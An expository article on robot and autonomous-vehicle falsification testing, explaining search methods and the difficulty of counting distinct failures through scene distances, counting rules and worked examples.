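# Counting distinct failures when comparing robot falsification methods

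## Searching for robot failures and counting what is found

Falsification tests robots and automated vehicles by searching for situations in which they fail. A program, called a search method or falsifier, sets up a test, usually in simulation, runs the robot through it, and in most versions uses the outcome to decide what to try next. The method is called falsification because one failure is enough to disprove the claim that a robot always meets its requirements, which no number of successful runs can prove.

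Engineers use falsification because they can't get stronger guarantees for most real machines. A mathematical proof of safety needs a model of the system's internals, and Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that such proofs often scale badly to large problems. Black-box testing needs no such model because it only feeds in inputs and observes the resulting behaviour. Corso and colleagues divide it into three tasks, which are finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Falsification in the strict sense is the first task, and it ends as soon as one failure is found.

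To compare two falsifiers, researchers often give each the same number of tests and count the failures. Ten failures count the same whether they come from ten separate weaknesses or just one, so a ranking based on this count may favor a falsifier that keeps finding the same weakness.

### The parts of a test

One example, a robot arm that picks up an object and puts it down, is enough to define the terms. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) simulates this task with a Franka Panda, a seven-jointed arm with a two-fingered gripper. The paper is a company's own preprint, so its numbers deserve some caution. The system under test is the arm and the program that controls it.

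Kim varies eight task parameters, including the object's surface friction, mass (50 grams to 2 kilograms), size, and shape, and the number of obstacles nearby. A scenario is one choice of value for each parameter. A rollout is one execution of the robot in a scenario, and a trajectory is the record over time of what the arm and the object did. Kim's simulator updates the physics 60 times a second and stops a rollout after 15 seconds, so a trajectory can have up to 900 steps.

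The requirement is that the object must come to rest within 3 centimetres of its target before time runs out, and the arm must touch nothing else on the way. A rollout that violates this requirement is a failure, whether because of a missed grasp, a dropped object, a collision or a timeout.

The safety margin measures how far a robot was from the line between passing and failing, which a pass or fail result alone does not show. It is positive when the robot met the requirement and negative when it did not. If an object must land within 3 centimetres of the target, landing 1 centimetre away gives a margin of 2 centimetres, and landing 5 centimetres away gives a margin of minus 2. For the rule against touching obstacles, the natural margin is the smallest gap between the arm and any obstacle during the trajectory. Corso and colleagues use the term robustness for the version of this measure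 that comes from formal specification languages, and warn that it can be difficult to optimise, partly because quantities with large numerical values can dominate the rest.

Controllers and simulators often contain some randomness, so a robot may drop an object in one run of a scenario, called a rollout, and hold it in the next. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, therefore run each scenario four times. They test vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They count a scenario if the robot fails in one to three of the four rollouts, and leave out those in which it fails all four, because they want scenarios that the robot can sometimes solve. "Number of failures" can thus mean failing rollouts or failing scenarios,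 and readers have to check which one a paper reports.

A search method's budget is the number of rollouts or the amount of time it is allowed. Kim runs 10,000 rollouts in a single campaign. Zhao and colleagues allow each method 3,200, enough to run 800 scenarios four times each. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 on a physical arm. Methods given the same number of rollouts can take different amounts of time. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave every method 50 simulator runs to test a simulated self-driving car. One method needed 30 to 40 hours to propose and run its 50 roads, and another finished in about half an hour.

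### How a search method picks the next scenario

Random sampling draws every scenario from a fixed distribution and ignores earlier results. It is simple and unbiased, but slow to find failures in a competent robot. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) gives this slowness as the reason for developing a better method. Later experiments by Xu and colleagues support this reasoning. On a simulated parking task, 50 random scenarios produced an average of 0.5 failures that were not already on record.

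Evolutionary search keeps a population of scenarios, discards those the robot handled well, and makes new ones by combining and slightly altering those it handled badly. A popular variant, CMA-ES, replaces the population with a bell-shaped probability distribution over the parameters. It draws a batch of scenarios from the distribution, runs them, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the worst results.

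Bayesian optimisation fits a surrogate, a statistical model that is quick to evaluate, to all the results so far. For any untried scenario, the surrogate predicts the margin and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. An acquisition function combines the two into a score, and the tester runs the scenario with the best score, then refits the surrogate. This suits rollouts that take a lot of time or computation, though Corso and colleagues note that the usual surrogate, a Gaussian process, performs poorly with many parameters or many data points.

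A surrogate model can also be used to estimate overall performance instead of searching for failures. Liao and colleagues fit one to a real arm's performance across object positions, table heights and camera views, then choose the trial they expect to most reduce their uncertainty about overall performance. Finding failures in one region is a reason for a falsifier to run more trials there, but not for a method of this kind.

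Hybrid methods are also common. Biagiola and Tonella's tool, Indago, trains a classifier on the passes and failures that a reinforcement-learning agent (a controller that learns by trial and error) produced during its training. An evolutionary or hill-climbing search then looks for scenarios in which the classifier rates the agent as likely to fail. In the main versions, the search starts from failures in the training log.

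### Why the same failure keeps turning up

Suppose the arm puts an object down 5 centimetres from its target, a margin of minus 2. Suppose also that moving the object's starting position by 1 centimetre never changes the landing error by more than half a centimetre. Then every starting position less than 4 centimetres from the original also fails. Measured to the nearest millimetre, that disc contains about 5,000 starting positions, and finer measurement would give more. In general, if a scenario has a margin of −m and the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance between scenarios, all scenarios closer than m/L also fail. One weakness can therefore produce as many failures as the budget allows.

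Kim's data roughly show such a region. Kim fits a curve to the simulated rollouts to estimate, for a given object mass, the friction at which the arm's chance of success is one half. The fitted threshold is about 0.56 for a half-kilogram object and about 0.82 for a one-kilogram object. Objects with friction below the threshold for their mass are on the failing side, and they form a single connected region of heavy, slippery things. The curve is approximate because the model behind it separates successes from failures imperfectly.

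Failures also tend to cluster in ordinary software. *Adaptive random testing* is a family of techniques that spread test inputs apart for this reason, and *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) collects observations that failure-causing inputs often form contiguous regions, some compact and some long and thin. Those observations come from conventional programs, so for robots the argument relies more on smoothness, which sometimes fails. *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhong, Kaiser and Ray, 2021) shows a simulated drive in which a small change in the speed of the car ahead turns a crash into a safe outcome. A failing scenario usually has failing neighbours, but a tester cannot assume that any particular neighbour will fail.

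Some parameters make no difference. Zhong and colleagues give the example of changing the colour of an object that the car never sees, which produces a new list of settings but essentially the same violation. A near-duplicate is a failure that differs from an earlier one only in ways that do not matter for the purpose at hand.

Regions of failure make near-duplicates possible, and the search methods then produce them in quantity. An evolutionary search breeds from its worst results, so once it has found a bad region most of its offspring land there. Bayesian optimisation does the same whenever its acquisition function puts more weight on low predicted margins than on uncertainty. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most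 likely or the most severe. Zhao and colleagues observed something close to this on the robot arm. CMA-ES, with failure rate as its only target, broadly matched their diversity-seeking search in the number of failing scenarios for two of the three models, but its scenarios clustered around a few configurations. (On the third and most robust model it found fewer.)

An optimiser is designed to find low margins, so it makes sense for it to search near a known failure. Finding the same failure repeatedly becomes a problem only when someone adds up the results.

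Searches that start from recorded failures can also repeat those failures. If the search changes a starting scenario very little or not at all, it returns a failure that was already in the log. In one set of DreamTest runs, most of the failures were replays of this kind. Xu and colleagues conclude that raw failure counts include both new failures and rediscovered ones.

### What a raw count is good for

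The raw count is the number of failing rollouts or scenarios, without merging near-duplicates. It is still used because it takes no extra work, since every rollout already ends in a pass or a fail. It also needs no judgement beyond the requirement itself, such as how similar two failures must be to count as one, so two laboratories with the same logs and requirement will get the same number.

If a tester draws scenarios independently from the distribution that the robot will meet in use, the number of failures divided by the number of rollouts estimates the probability that the robot fails. Repeated failures of the same kind belong in this estimate. If heavy, slippery objects account for 60 of 100 failures, that is because the robot meets them often and drops them often, and merging those 60 failures into one would make the estimate too low.

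The condition is hard to meet, even with random sampling. Kim's first campaign spread 10,000 scenarios evenly over the allowed ranges and recorded 6,668 failures. This puts the failure rate under that even spread at 67 per cent, accurate to about one percentage point. But no warehouse has stock spread evenly from 50 grams to 2 kilograms and from very slippery to very rough, so the rate in any particular warehouse could be far from 67 per cent. The rate also doesn't show where the failures are. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) distinguishes the failure rate, the share of all inputs that fail, from the failure pattern, the shape and location of the failing inputs.

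When the search chooses its own scenarios, the failure count no longer gives the robot's failure rate. Kim ran a second campaign of 10,000 rollouts with the same arm and controller, but drew the scenarios from the zone where the first campaign had found success rates between 30 and 70 per cent. The failures fell to 3,615, although the robot had not improved. On raw count, uniform sampling would beat the targeted method by nearly two to one, even though the targeted method was mapping the border between success and failure, as Kim intended.

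Zhao and colleagues report a similar effect. They held out some of the failure scenarios found by each of three search methods and reran the original models on them. One model succeeded in 98 per cent of rollouts on the standard tasks, 77 per cent on the scenarios from random sampling, 55 per cent on those from CMA-ES and 38 per cent on those from the diversity-seeking search. For another model, the scenarios from the diversity-seeking search were the easiest, with 55 per cent success compared with 28 and 29 per cent on the other two sets. Every scenario was included because it had already caused a failure, so none of these figures measures how often the robot would fail in use.

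Comparing robots on one fixed list of scenarios is safer. Zhao and colleagues retrain the first of those models, and its success on the hardest set rises from 38 to 82 per cent. This change reflects the model, because the scenarios stayed the same. The number of rollouts before the first failure is also a fair measure of a search method, since a first failure cannot repeat an earlier one from the same search. However, if the search started from the log, the first failure can still be a replay of a logged one.

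Statisticians correct for a search choosing its own scenarios by weighting each failure by how likely its scenario is in reality relative to how likely the search was to pick it. Suppose a failure region comes up once in 1,000 scenarios in normal use, and a search spends half of its 100 rollouts there. The raw share of failures is 50 per cent. Each of the 50 failures gets a weight of 0.001 divided by 0.5, or 1/500, so the weighted average over all 100 rollouts is one in 1,000. According to Corso and colleagues, this requires a model of how likely scenarios are in reality, a known probability for each choice the search makes, and some chance of the search picking each failure scenario that could really occur. Many falsifiers meet none of these conditions. For example, a hill climber that starts from logged failures has no stated probability of proposing any given scenario.

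Even a perfect estimate of the failure probability would not settle the comparison between search methods. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimating the probability also covers the other tasks, because failures are found along the way, but the probability itself combines all failure regions into one number. A robot with a single weakness that causes failure in 1 per cent of rollouts gets the same number as a robot with ten separate weaknesses at 0.1 per cent each, even though engineers would have ten problems to repair in the second robot.

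## What makes two failures the same failure

To tell whether a robot has ten weaknesses or one, we need a rule for when two failures are the same. If an arm drops a cup twice, the two drops may share a starting position, a sequence of movements, a broken requirement or an underlying defect, and they can share any of these without sharing the rest. Published counts differ in which of these they compare, even when they use the same word. Zhong and colleagues count "unique" violations by comparing the settings of each scenario, while Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, count "unique" failures by comparing how two cars moved just before they crashed.

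### Four kinds of sameness

Two failures come from the same scenario when their parameters are equal or nearly equal. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin and Friedl (2026) test software that describes the inside of a car from a camera image, and note that two failing scenes may differ only in a slight turn of a suitcase. An engineer looking for something to repair gains little from the second scene, but someone who wants to map the failing region may need such pairs. *DriveFuzz* (2022), which presents a search tool for faults in self-driving software, contains a small map of this kind. While turning, the driving program Autoware hit an obstacle placed between 14.6 and 15.26 metres from the car's starting position, but not one nearer or farther away. Finding both ends of this 66-centimetre range takes runs with nearly equal distances,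 and a rule that merged all failures within a metre of each other would count the whole range as one failure.

Two failures show the same behaviour when the robot did much the same thing in both, even if the settings differed. A tester can describe behaviour finely, as positions and speeds over time, or coarsely, as a series of events such as a car cutting in, braking and being hit. Two cut-ins with slightly different sideways offsets may look distinct as trajectories even though the events are identical. Humeniuk and colleagues used both descriptions to test two learned driving controllers on a simulated two-lane highway. For each controller, the fine description left roughly 200 unique failures, and grouping similar series of events reduced these to about 12.

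Grouping failures by behaviour is a sensible way to choose retraining data. Zhong and colleagues cut a learned driving controller's violations by 75 to 100 per cent by training it further on violations that their search had found. But if most of the training examples show one kind of cut-in, the controller gets little practice at avoiding rarer mistakes. An engineer would probably take several examples from each behaviour group, because the controller also has to cope with variety within a group. *Guardian* (2025), which deals with detecting the failures of robot arms, similarly organises its generated examples by named types of error, including five in planning (among them choosing the wrong object, doing steps in the wrong order and leaving a step out) and others in carrying out a step.

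Failures can be grouped by the rule they break, which is where a regulator starts. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. By early December 2025, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*, the Austin school district knew of 20 incidents of Waymo's driverless cars illegally passing a stopped bus, and Atlanta's schools knew of six. All 26 incidents broke the same rule, and Waymo responded with a single recall of 3,067 vehicles for one software issue. According to the company's explanation, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, a car waiting for the bus could classify itself as being in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road.

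In 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened a query into the recall because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the agency wants to know whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. (Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026.) The later incidents broke the same rule as the earlier ones, but they may have had a different cause.

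Regulators also see a simpler kind of duplicate, two reports of one crash. NHTSA warns that the totals in some of its charts exceed the number of crashes, partly because several companies may report the same crash. A Federal Register notice describes a change to the reporting order that removes this duplication, except where the companies have different information.

Two failures have the same cause when removing one defect or weakness would make both disappear. A repair team wants to count causes because that count comes closest to the number of separate repairs. *A Comprehensive Empirical Investigation on Failure Clustering in Parallel Debugging* (2022) examines a similar practice in ordinary software, where developers may divide failing tests into non-overlapping groups to work on several faults at once. Even a count by cause depends on the level of detail. *A Survey on Automated Driving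 System Testing* (2022) summarises a study that sorted 499 bugs in Autoware and Apollo, another driving program, into 13 root causes, such as algorithms, data and memory. The developers had 499 bugs to fix, but a manager deciding which kind of mistake to guard against would find the count of 13 more useful.

### Where the four come apart

One cause can produce two behaviours. *DriveFuzz* reports a planning fault in Behavior Agent, a driving program from the developers of the CARLA simulator. When the car missed a point on its route, it attempted impossible manoeuvres to get back there. Depending on the location and on what was nearby, it hit something in some scenarios and left its lane in others. Counting by behaviour or by violated requirement gives two failures, although the developers have one missing feature to add. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*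 (2025) suggests that this is not a rarity. One type of repair, correcting how data flows through the program, accounts for 364 of 2,473 recorded symptom instances and appears across many different symptoms. (These are repairs of one type, not repairs of one bug, so the evidence is indirect.)

Two causes can also produce one behaviour. In two DriveFuzz cases, a car driven by Autoware left its path in a turn and crashed. In the first, a badly chosen setting made the car cut across the kerb on sharp right turns. In the second, Autoware steered further and further left to follow the curve, but the simulator did not apply the commands properly and the car drove into a building. An engineer who merged the two cases because they looked alike would miss the simulator fault. Counting failures by the requirement they violate would merge far more, because 15 of the 17 new Autoware bugs in the DriveFuzz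 results led to a collision in at least one scenario.

A single run can also break several rules. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports 169 failing runs from running DriveFuzz 1,000 times on Autoware. Those runs had 259 violation labels: 23 for collisions, 10 for getting stuck, 76 for leaving the lane and 150 for running a red light. Adding up violations therefore gives a larger number than the raw count of failing runs it was meant to refine.

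No single count can serve all four purposes, because each depends on differences that another must ignore. If Waymo's engineers treated 26 incidents as 26 defects, they would waste most of their effort. If the regulator treated them as one because they shared a defect, it would lose track of how often cars drove past children getting off a bus. In the highway experiment by Humeniuk and colleagues, all failures are collisions, so each controller has one failure by requirement, but about 12 by events and about 200 by trajectory, and none of these is the true number. Readers cannot judge a paper's count of "distinct failures" unless the paper states what the count is for.

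### Why every counting rule has to cut somewhere

Even after choosing a purpose, a tester can't treat two failures as the same just because they are similar. Failure 1 may be similar to failure 2, and failure 2 to failure 3, while failure 1 is not similar to failure 3. Sameness has to be transitive, or the failures don't fall into separate groups that can be counted.

The number of distinct failures a tester reports can depend on the order in which the search finds them. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a car's speed can range from 0 to 10 metres per second, and two speeds count as equal if they differ by less than 15 per cent of that range, or 1.5 metres per second. Suppose speed is the only setting that varies, and a tester keeps each new crash only if it differs from every crash already kept. Crashes at 3 and 4 metres per second match, as do crashes at 4 and 5, but crashes at 3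 and 5 do not. If the search finds the crashes in the order 3, 4, 5, the tester keeps those at 3 and 5 and reports two failures. If the search finds the crash at 4 first, both of the others match it and the tester reports one.

A chain of failures, each nearly identical to the next, can stretch across the whole failing region. For example, a robot arm might drop a cup from every starting position between 10 and 32 centimetres along a table. Each failure has a nearly identical neighbour, but the two ends of the chain are 22 centimetres apart. The tester can count the whole chain as one failure, despite the distance between its ends, or split it and count two nearly identical neighbours as different failures.

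Any rule that splits an unbroken chain of failures into groups must separate some failures that are almost identical. If a rule never separates two failures less than a tenth of a millimetre apart, it must put the whole chain in one group, because the chain can be crossed from end to end in steps shorter than that, and each step stays inside the same group. A rule that splits the chain must therefore separate some pair closer than a tenth of a millimetre, and the same argument works for any smaller distance.

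A counting rule turns a list of failures into a number of distinct failures. It specifies which description of each failure to compare, how to measure the distance between descriptions, how to form groups, and what threshold to use. When failures form a chain, with each one close to the next but the two ends far apart, every counting rule either merges the chain or cuts it, and authors should report where the cut falls.

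One way to guarantee transitivity is to require two failures to share some property exactly, instead of just being close. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) calls two test cases logically equivalent if they allow exactly the same set of safe control policies, meaning ways of driving through the situation. Adding a vehicle that should make no difference to the autopilot, such as one behind the approaching car, produces an equivalent test. This definition therefore groups near-duplicates made by moving irrelevant objects. However, it requires a model of which policies are safe, and it can still separate nearly identical tests, for example when shifting a car by a centimetre rules out one borderline manoeuvre.

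A failure can have more than one cause, so a shared cause may not settle whether two failures are the same. The 66-centimetre window in *DriveFuzz* comes from two faults. Autoware's perception software measured the distance to the obstacle from the centre of the car, and its planning software also ignored the car's size. Correcting either fault might have prevented the crash. *Data Mining-Based Techniques for Software Fault Localization* (2025) describes the general situation for ordinary programs, where some failing runs contain two faults and others contain only one of them.

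Saying that failures were counted by cause does not fully specify the counting rule. Suppose fault P causes one failure, P and Q together cause a second, and Q causes a third. Linking failures that share any cause gives one group, because the second failure shares a cause with each of the others. Counting the faults themselves gives two, and grouping only failures with exactly the same set of faults gives three.

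Cao and colleagues took 30 of their failing Autoware runs and had six language models propose variants that would keep what went wrong while changing details such as the weather or the other road users. Of the 180 variants they examined closely, 94 triggered a violation of some kind. Two doctoral students compared videos and driving records of the variants with the original failures, and judged that 65 variants clearly kept the original mechanism, 34 were partial or borderline, and 81 did not keep it. If the borderline cases count, 99 variants (55 per cent) show the same failure as their originals. If they don't, the share is 36 per cent. At least five of these 99 variants triggered no recorded violation, so a run can apparently resemble a failure in its mechanism and still pass.

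Cao and colleagues keep a middle category, which is more honest than forcing a yes or no on weak evidence. But distinct failures can't be counted until someone decides how to count the cases in that category.

### A worked example with two search methods

Which search method appears better can depend on where a rule draws the boundaries between distinct failures. Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a cup from a table and put it on a shelf, and only the cup's starting position varies, from 0 to 100 centimetres along the table. The robot has three weaknesses: its grip slips when the cup starts between 10 and 32 centimetres, the arm hits the shelf between 58 and 64, and the camera cannot see the cup between 88 and 92. The robot fails at every position in these ranges and succeeds everywhere else.

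Two search methods get the same budget. Method A finds ten failures, at 20.0, 20.2, 20.4, 20.6, 20.8, 21.0, 21.2, 21.4, 60 and 90 centimetres. Method B finds five, at 12, 18, 24, 30 and 62. The counting rule links any two failures from the same method that are no further apart than a threshold, then counts the connected groups, treating a failure with no links as a group of one.

| Threshold | Groups for A | Groups for B | Ahead |
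|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 cm | 10 | 5 | A |
| 0.2 to under 6 cm | 3 | 5 | B |
| 6 to under 30 cm | 3 | 2 | A |
| 30 to under 32 cm | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| 32 to under 38.6 cm | 2 | 1 | A |
| 38.6 cm or more | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| By cause, no threshold | 3 | 2 | A |

If the linking distance is below 0.2 centimetres, no failures are grouped and A leads by 10 to 5. At 0.2 centimetres, A's eight failures between 20.0 and 21.4 form one chain, which leaves A with three groups. B's failures are all at least 6 centimetres apart, so B still has five and takes the lead. At 6 centimetres, B's failures at 12, 18, 24 and 30 also form a chain, so B drops to two groups and A leads again, by 3 to 2. From 30 centimetres, the rule starts to merge different weaknesses, beginning with A's shelf collision at 60 and its unseen cup at 90.

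With a threshold between 6 and 30 centimetres, the groups match the causes exactly, but a tester couldn't use this to choose one without already knowing the causes. On another robot, two weaknesses might lie 5 centimetres apart, and a threshold of 6 could merge them. The failures alone also don't show why there is a gap between 12 and 18 centimetres. The robot might succeed there, or B might never have tested it. A failure at 15 centimetres would make a single region more likely, so rollouts between known failures are worth recording, whether they pass or fail.

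B's lead at small thresholds reflects a real difference in coverage. B's failures in the grip region span 18 of its 22 centimetres, compared with 1.4 for A's, so someone mapping that region learns much more from B. A is better for repair because it found the camera problem and B did not. If the requirements are that the cup must reach the shelf and that the arm must touch nothing on the way, each method has found violations of both, so a count by requirement gives a tie at two.

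The count also depends on the grouping method, even at a fixed scale. Instead of linking neighbours, a tester could divide the table into 10-centimetre cells and count the cells that contain a failure. With cells starting at 0, 10, 20 and so on, B leads by 4 to 3. There is no safety reason to prefer these boundaries to ones shifted by 1 centimetre, with cells starting at 1, 11, 21 and so on. But the shift splits A's chain at 21.0 and puts B's failures at 12 and 18 in one cell and those at 24 and 30 in another, so A leads by 4 to 3.

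### Measuring the drop in performance instead

Some work measures how far the robot's performance falls instead of counting failures. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from an object that a robot handles well and searches for a plausible change of shape that makes the robot fail. The method moves a few points on the object's surface, tests the new shape in simulation over a batch of starting poses, and generates further shapes from the ones that hurt performance most.

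Their main score, the final drop, is the largest relative fall in success rate across all the shapes the search tries. If the robot succeeds at rate S₀ on the original object and S on a changed one, the drop for that shape is (S₀ − S)/S₀. In simulated grasping of 22 household objects, the best version of the search reached an average final drop of 76 per cent. The researchers also printed two altered USB plugs and ran 40 insertion trials with each on a physical arm. The arm succeeded in 90 per cent of trials with the original plug, 22.5 per cent with one altered plug and 55 per cent with the other, relative drops of 75 and 39 per cent.

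Near-duplicates don't inflate this score, because finding the worst shape a hundred times doesn't change the maximum. The score also needs no similarity threshold, and it distinguishes a shape that causes an occasional miss from one that makes the robot fail almost every time. It is better than a count for measuring how badly a small change can hurt a controller.

But a maximum records only the worst case. The score for the two printed plugs would be 75 per cent, and removing the second plug or adding twenty more like it would not change that. In the cup example, a search over positions instead of shapes would reach a drop of 100 per cent with either method, although A found three weaknesses and B two. The score also does not measure harm, because a plug that misses the socket gently and one that breaks it both count as failed trials. When the search tries many shapes with a limited number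 of trials each, some will look worse than they are by bad luck, and the maximum tends to select them. Fresh trials on the chosen shapes guard against this, and here the physical results were fairly close to the simulated success rates of 25 and 45 per cent.

Goel and colleagues state that their method does not aim to explain why a shape causes failure, but their retraining experiment comes close to testing for a shared cause. They trained one copy of the controller further on the first altered plug and another copy on the second. Success on the physical arm rose to 90 per cent for the first copy and 82.5 per cent for the second. If the first copy had also succeeded with the second plug, that would have suggested one weakness behind both failures. The published results for the physical arm don't include tests of either copy on the other's plug, so the two shapes could represent one weakness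 or two.

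## Distances between scenes and between trajectories

To apply a counting rule, a tester needs to measure how different two failures are. The tester can compare their scenes, meaning the settings chosen before each run, or the trajectories that followed. A search method can compute a scene distance before running a rollout, which helps it decide what to try next. A trajectory distance can be computed only after the rollout, but it reflects how the robot failed as well as how the test began.

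### Comparing scenes one parameter at a time

The strictest rule treats two scenes as the same only when all their parameters match. Xu and colleagues use this rule in their experiments to remove replays of logged failures, counting a failure as novel unless all its parameters, rounded to four decimal places, equal those of a failure in the training log. The rule catches replays because a logged scene that a search returns unchanged has the same parameter values.

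The rule catches little else. Humanoid, one of Xu and colleagues' test systems, is a simulated two-legged robot. Its starting posture and joint speeds are set by 47 numbers, each within 0.03 of a reference value. Rounding leaves about 600 possible values for each number, so more than 10¹³⁰ starting states count as different. Turning one joint by a ten-thousandth of a radian is enough to make a logged failure count as new. The rule also compares new failures only with the log, not with each other. Xu and colleagues therefore compare trajectories after applying it.

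Zhong and colleagues count two violations as distinct when a large enough share of their parameters differ. Their search tool, AutoFuzz, compares violations of the same type, either collisions or departures from the road. A discrete parameter, such as a car's colour, differs when the two values are not identical. A continuous one, such as speed, differs when the gap is at least a set share of its allowed range, by default half. The share of parameters that must differ is measured against all those the tester can change and is 10 per cent by default, which means at least three parameters in a scenario with 26 and at least five in a scenario with 47. Zhong and colleagues reject an earlier rule that accepted a difference in a single parameter, because almost any change in a large scenario would then count as a new violation.

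AutoFuzz's rule tightens quickly as its thresholds rise. If all 26 parameters are continuous and a tester draws two scenes uniformly at random from the allowed ranges, the scenes count as different 97 per cent of the time under the default thresholds. The figure drops to 66 per cent if a fifth of the parameters have to differ, and to 22 per cent if a tenth have to differ by three quarters of their range. A new failure has to pass this comparison with every failure already on record.

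AutoFuzz's own counts also fell as the rule became stricter. In 300 simulations it found 169 unique violations under the defaults, 35 when a fifth of the parameters had to differ, and none when the gap had to be three quarters of the range. (The paper's column labels appear to swap the two thresholds, so these figures follow its stated defaults.) According to Zhong and colleagues, the tool found no violations in the last case because it could not find any scene that satisfied the rule, and so had nothing new to run. The zero therefore does not mean that the car had no other ways to crash.

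The rule also gives every parameter the same weight. Suppose a car hits the same stationary pedestrian twice, and the two scenes differ in the weather, the colour of a parked car and the position of a second pedestrian far down the road. Three of the 26 parameters differ, so the tester records two violations. If the scenes differ only in which side of the lane an obstacle is on, one parameter differs and the tester records one violation, even if the car swerved left in one run and right in the other.

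### Units, ranges and codes

A graded distance keeps the size of each difference instead of turning it into a yes or no. The usual choice is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, which depends on the units. Suppose an arm drops a cup in three scenes, and each scene is described by the cup's position in centimetres and the friction of its surface. The scenes are (10, 0.3), (12, 0.3) and (10, 0.8). In raw numbers, the second scene is 2 away from the first and the third is only 0.5 away, so the third looks nearer. If the tester divides each parameter by its allowed range, 100 centimetres for position and 1.0 for friction, the distances become 0.02 and 0.5, and the second scene is much nearer. Writing the position in metres would also reverse the order.

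In general, for scenes x and y with parameters 1 to n and ranges r₁ to rₙ, the scaled distance is

d(x, y) = √[ ((x₁ − y₁)/r₁)² + … + ((xₙ − yₙ)/rₙ)² ].

Scaling removes the units, but the result depends on the range. If the tester had let the cup move over only 4 centimetres, the 2-centimetre shift would count as 0.5 and the two scenes would tie. If the tester instead takes each range from the smallest and largest values in the collected data, one extreme scene from one search method stretches the range and shrinks the distances between every other method's failures.

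Even on a sensible scale, the distance between two failures does not show whether they are the same. With a one-kilogram object, Kim's arm fails more than half the time at frictions of both 0.3 and 0.8. Two drops that an engineer would blame on the same weak grip could therefore be a scaled distance of 0.5 apart.

Some parameters wrap around, so subtracting one value from another can overstate the distance between two scenes. In the Parking test of Biagiola and Tonella, a learned controller has to steer a car into a given slot, and the car's starting direction is a number from 0 to 1 that covers a full turn. Directions of 0.01 and 0.99 are 0.98 apart as numbers but differ by only about 7 degrees, so the tester has to measure the shorter way round the circle.

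Their driving test describes a track as a series of commands (straight, left, right, or start of a curve), and the tool converts each command to an integer for its failure classifier. If a tester computed distances from those integers, a left bend might be closer to a straight than to a right bend because of the numbering alone. It is safer to treat commands as either equal or different, as AutoFuzz does with discrete parameters.

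### Irrelevant parameters and unordered objects

Irrelevant parameters distort distances more as their number grows. The Parking test has 24 parameters. Suppose a tester scales them all to run from 0 to 1, and only one of them affects a certain failure. Two scenes at opposite ends of that parameter, and equal in everything else, are 1 apart. Each parameter with random values adds an average of one sixth to the squared distance, so two scenes that agree on the relevant parameter but have random values for the other 23 are typically about 1.96 apart, even though none of their differences affect the failure.

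In high dimensions, random scenes are also nearly the same distance from one another. With two parameters, the standard deviation of these distances is nearly half their average. With 24 parameters, it is about 12 per cent of the average, and roughly two thirds of pairs are between 1.76 and 2.24 apart. A slight change in the threshold can then move most pairs from "different" to "same".

A tester can remove a parameter from the distance after showing that it has no effect, for example by rerunning a failure with that parameter changed and checking that the trajectory stays the same. This requires extra rollouts, and the result may hold only near the scene tested, since a parked car's position can have no effect in one scene but change the trajectory in another where the car is in the robot's way.

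Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, reduce the number of dimensions instead. They extend Biagiola and Tonella's tool, Indago, to search for scenes that are likely to fail and also far from the scenes already selected. One version averages the Euclidean distances to the selected scenes. Another first applies principal component analysis, which replaces the original parameters with a few combinations of them along which the scenes vary most, and then measures the distance to the nearest cluster of selected scenes. Distances are easier to tell apart in fewer dimensions, but the combinations that vary most may have little to do with why the robot fails.

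When a scene contains several objects, the order in which a program lists them is usually arbitrary, but it can change the measured distance. Two identical cups at 10 and 40 centimetres can be listed as (10, 40) or (40, 10). The Euclidean distance between these lists is about 42 centimetres, although they describe the same scene. To avoid this, the tester can pair each cup in one scene with a cup in the other so that the total distance is as small as possible, which here is zero. Standard assignment algorithms find the best pairing without trying them all. The tester should pair only objects of the same kind, and must choose a penalty for objects left over when one scene contains more than the other.

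Where objects can occupy only fixed places, a better encoding has one yes-or-no entry for each place, which avoids the pairing. In one example from Biagiola and Tonella, the parked cars stand in slots 3, 5, 6, 8 and 13. Removing the car in slot 3 changes the list to 5, 6, 8, 13, 0, with the zero added to keep the length at five. All five entries then differ, by a total of 23. With a yes-or-no entry for each of the 20 slots, only one entry differs. Parking's 24 parameters encode the slots this way. Bartlett and colleagues use both yes-or-no entries, known as one-hot encoding, and zero-padding for features whose length varies.

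### Comparing images of scenes

The tester can compare camera images of scenes instead of lists of parameters. A neural network can turn each image into an embedding, a long list of numbers, after being trained to give similar numbers to images with similar content. The tester then measures the distance between embeddings, often as one minus the cosine of the angle between them. Swapping two identical cups doesn't change the image, so the order of the objects no longer matters. The tester can also use embeddings to compare object shapes that no short list of parameters describes well.

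An image embedding leaves out anything the camera doesn't record, so two boxes that look alike get the same embedding even if their weights differ and the arm holds one but drops the other. Changes in lighting or background may move the embedding a long way. This sensitivity is useful if the robot works from camera images, because poor light may cause it to fail, but it adds noise if the robot gets exact positions from the simulator.

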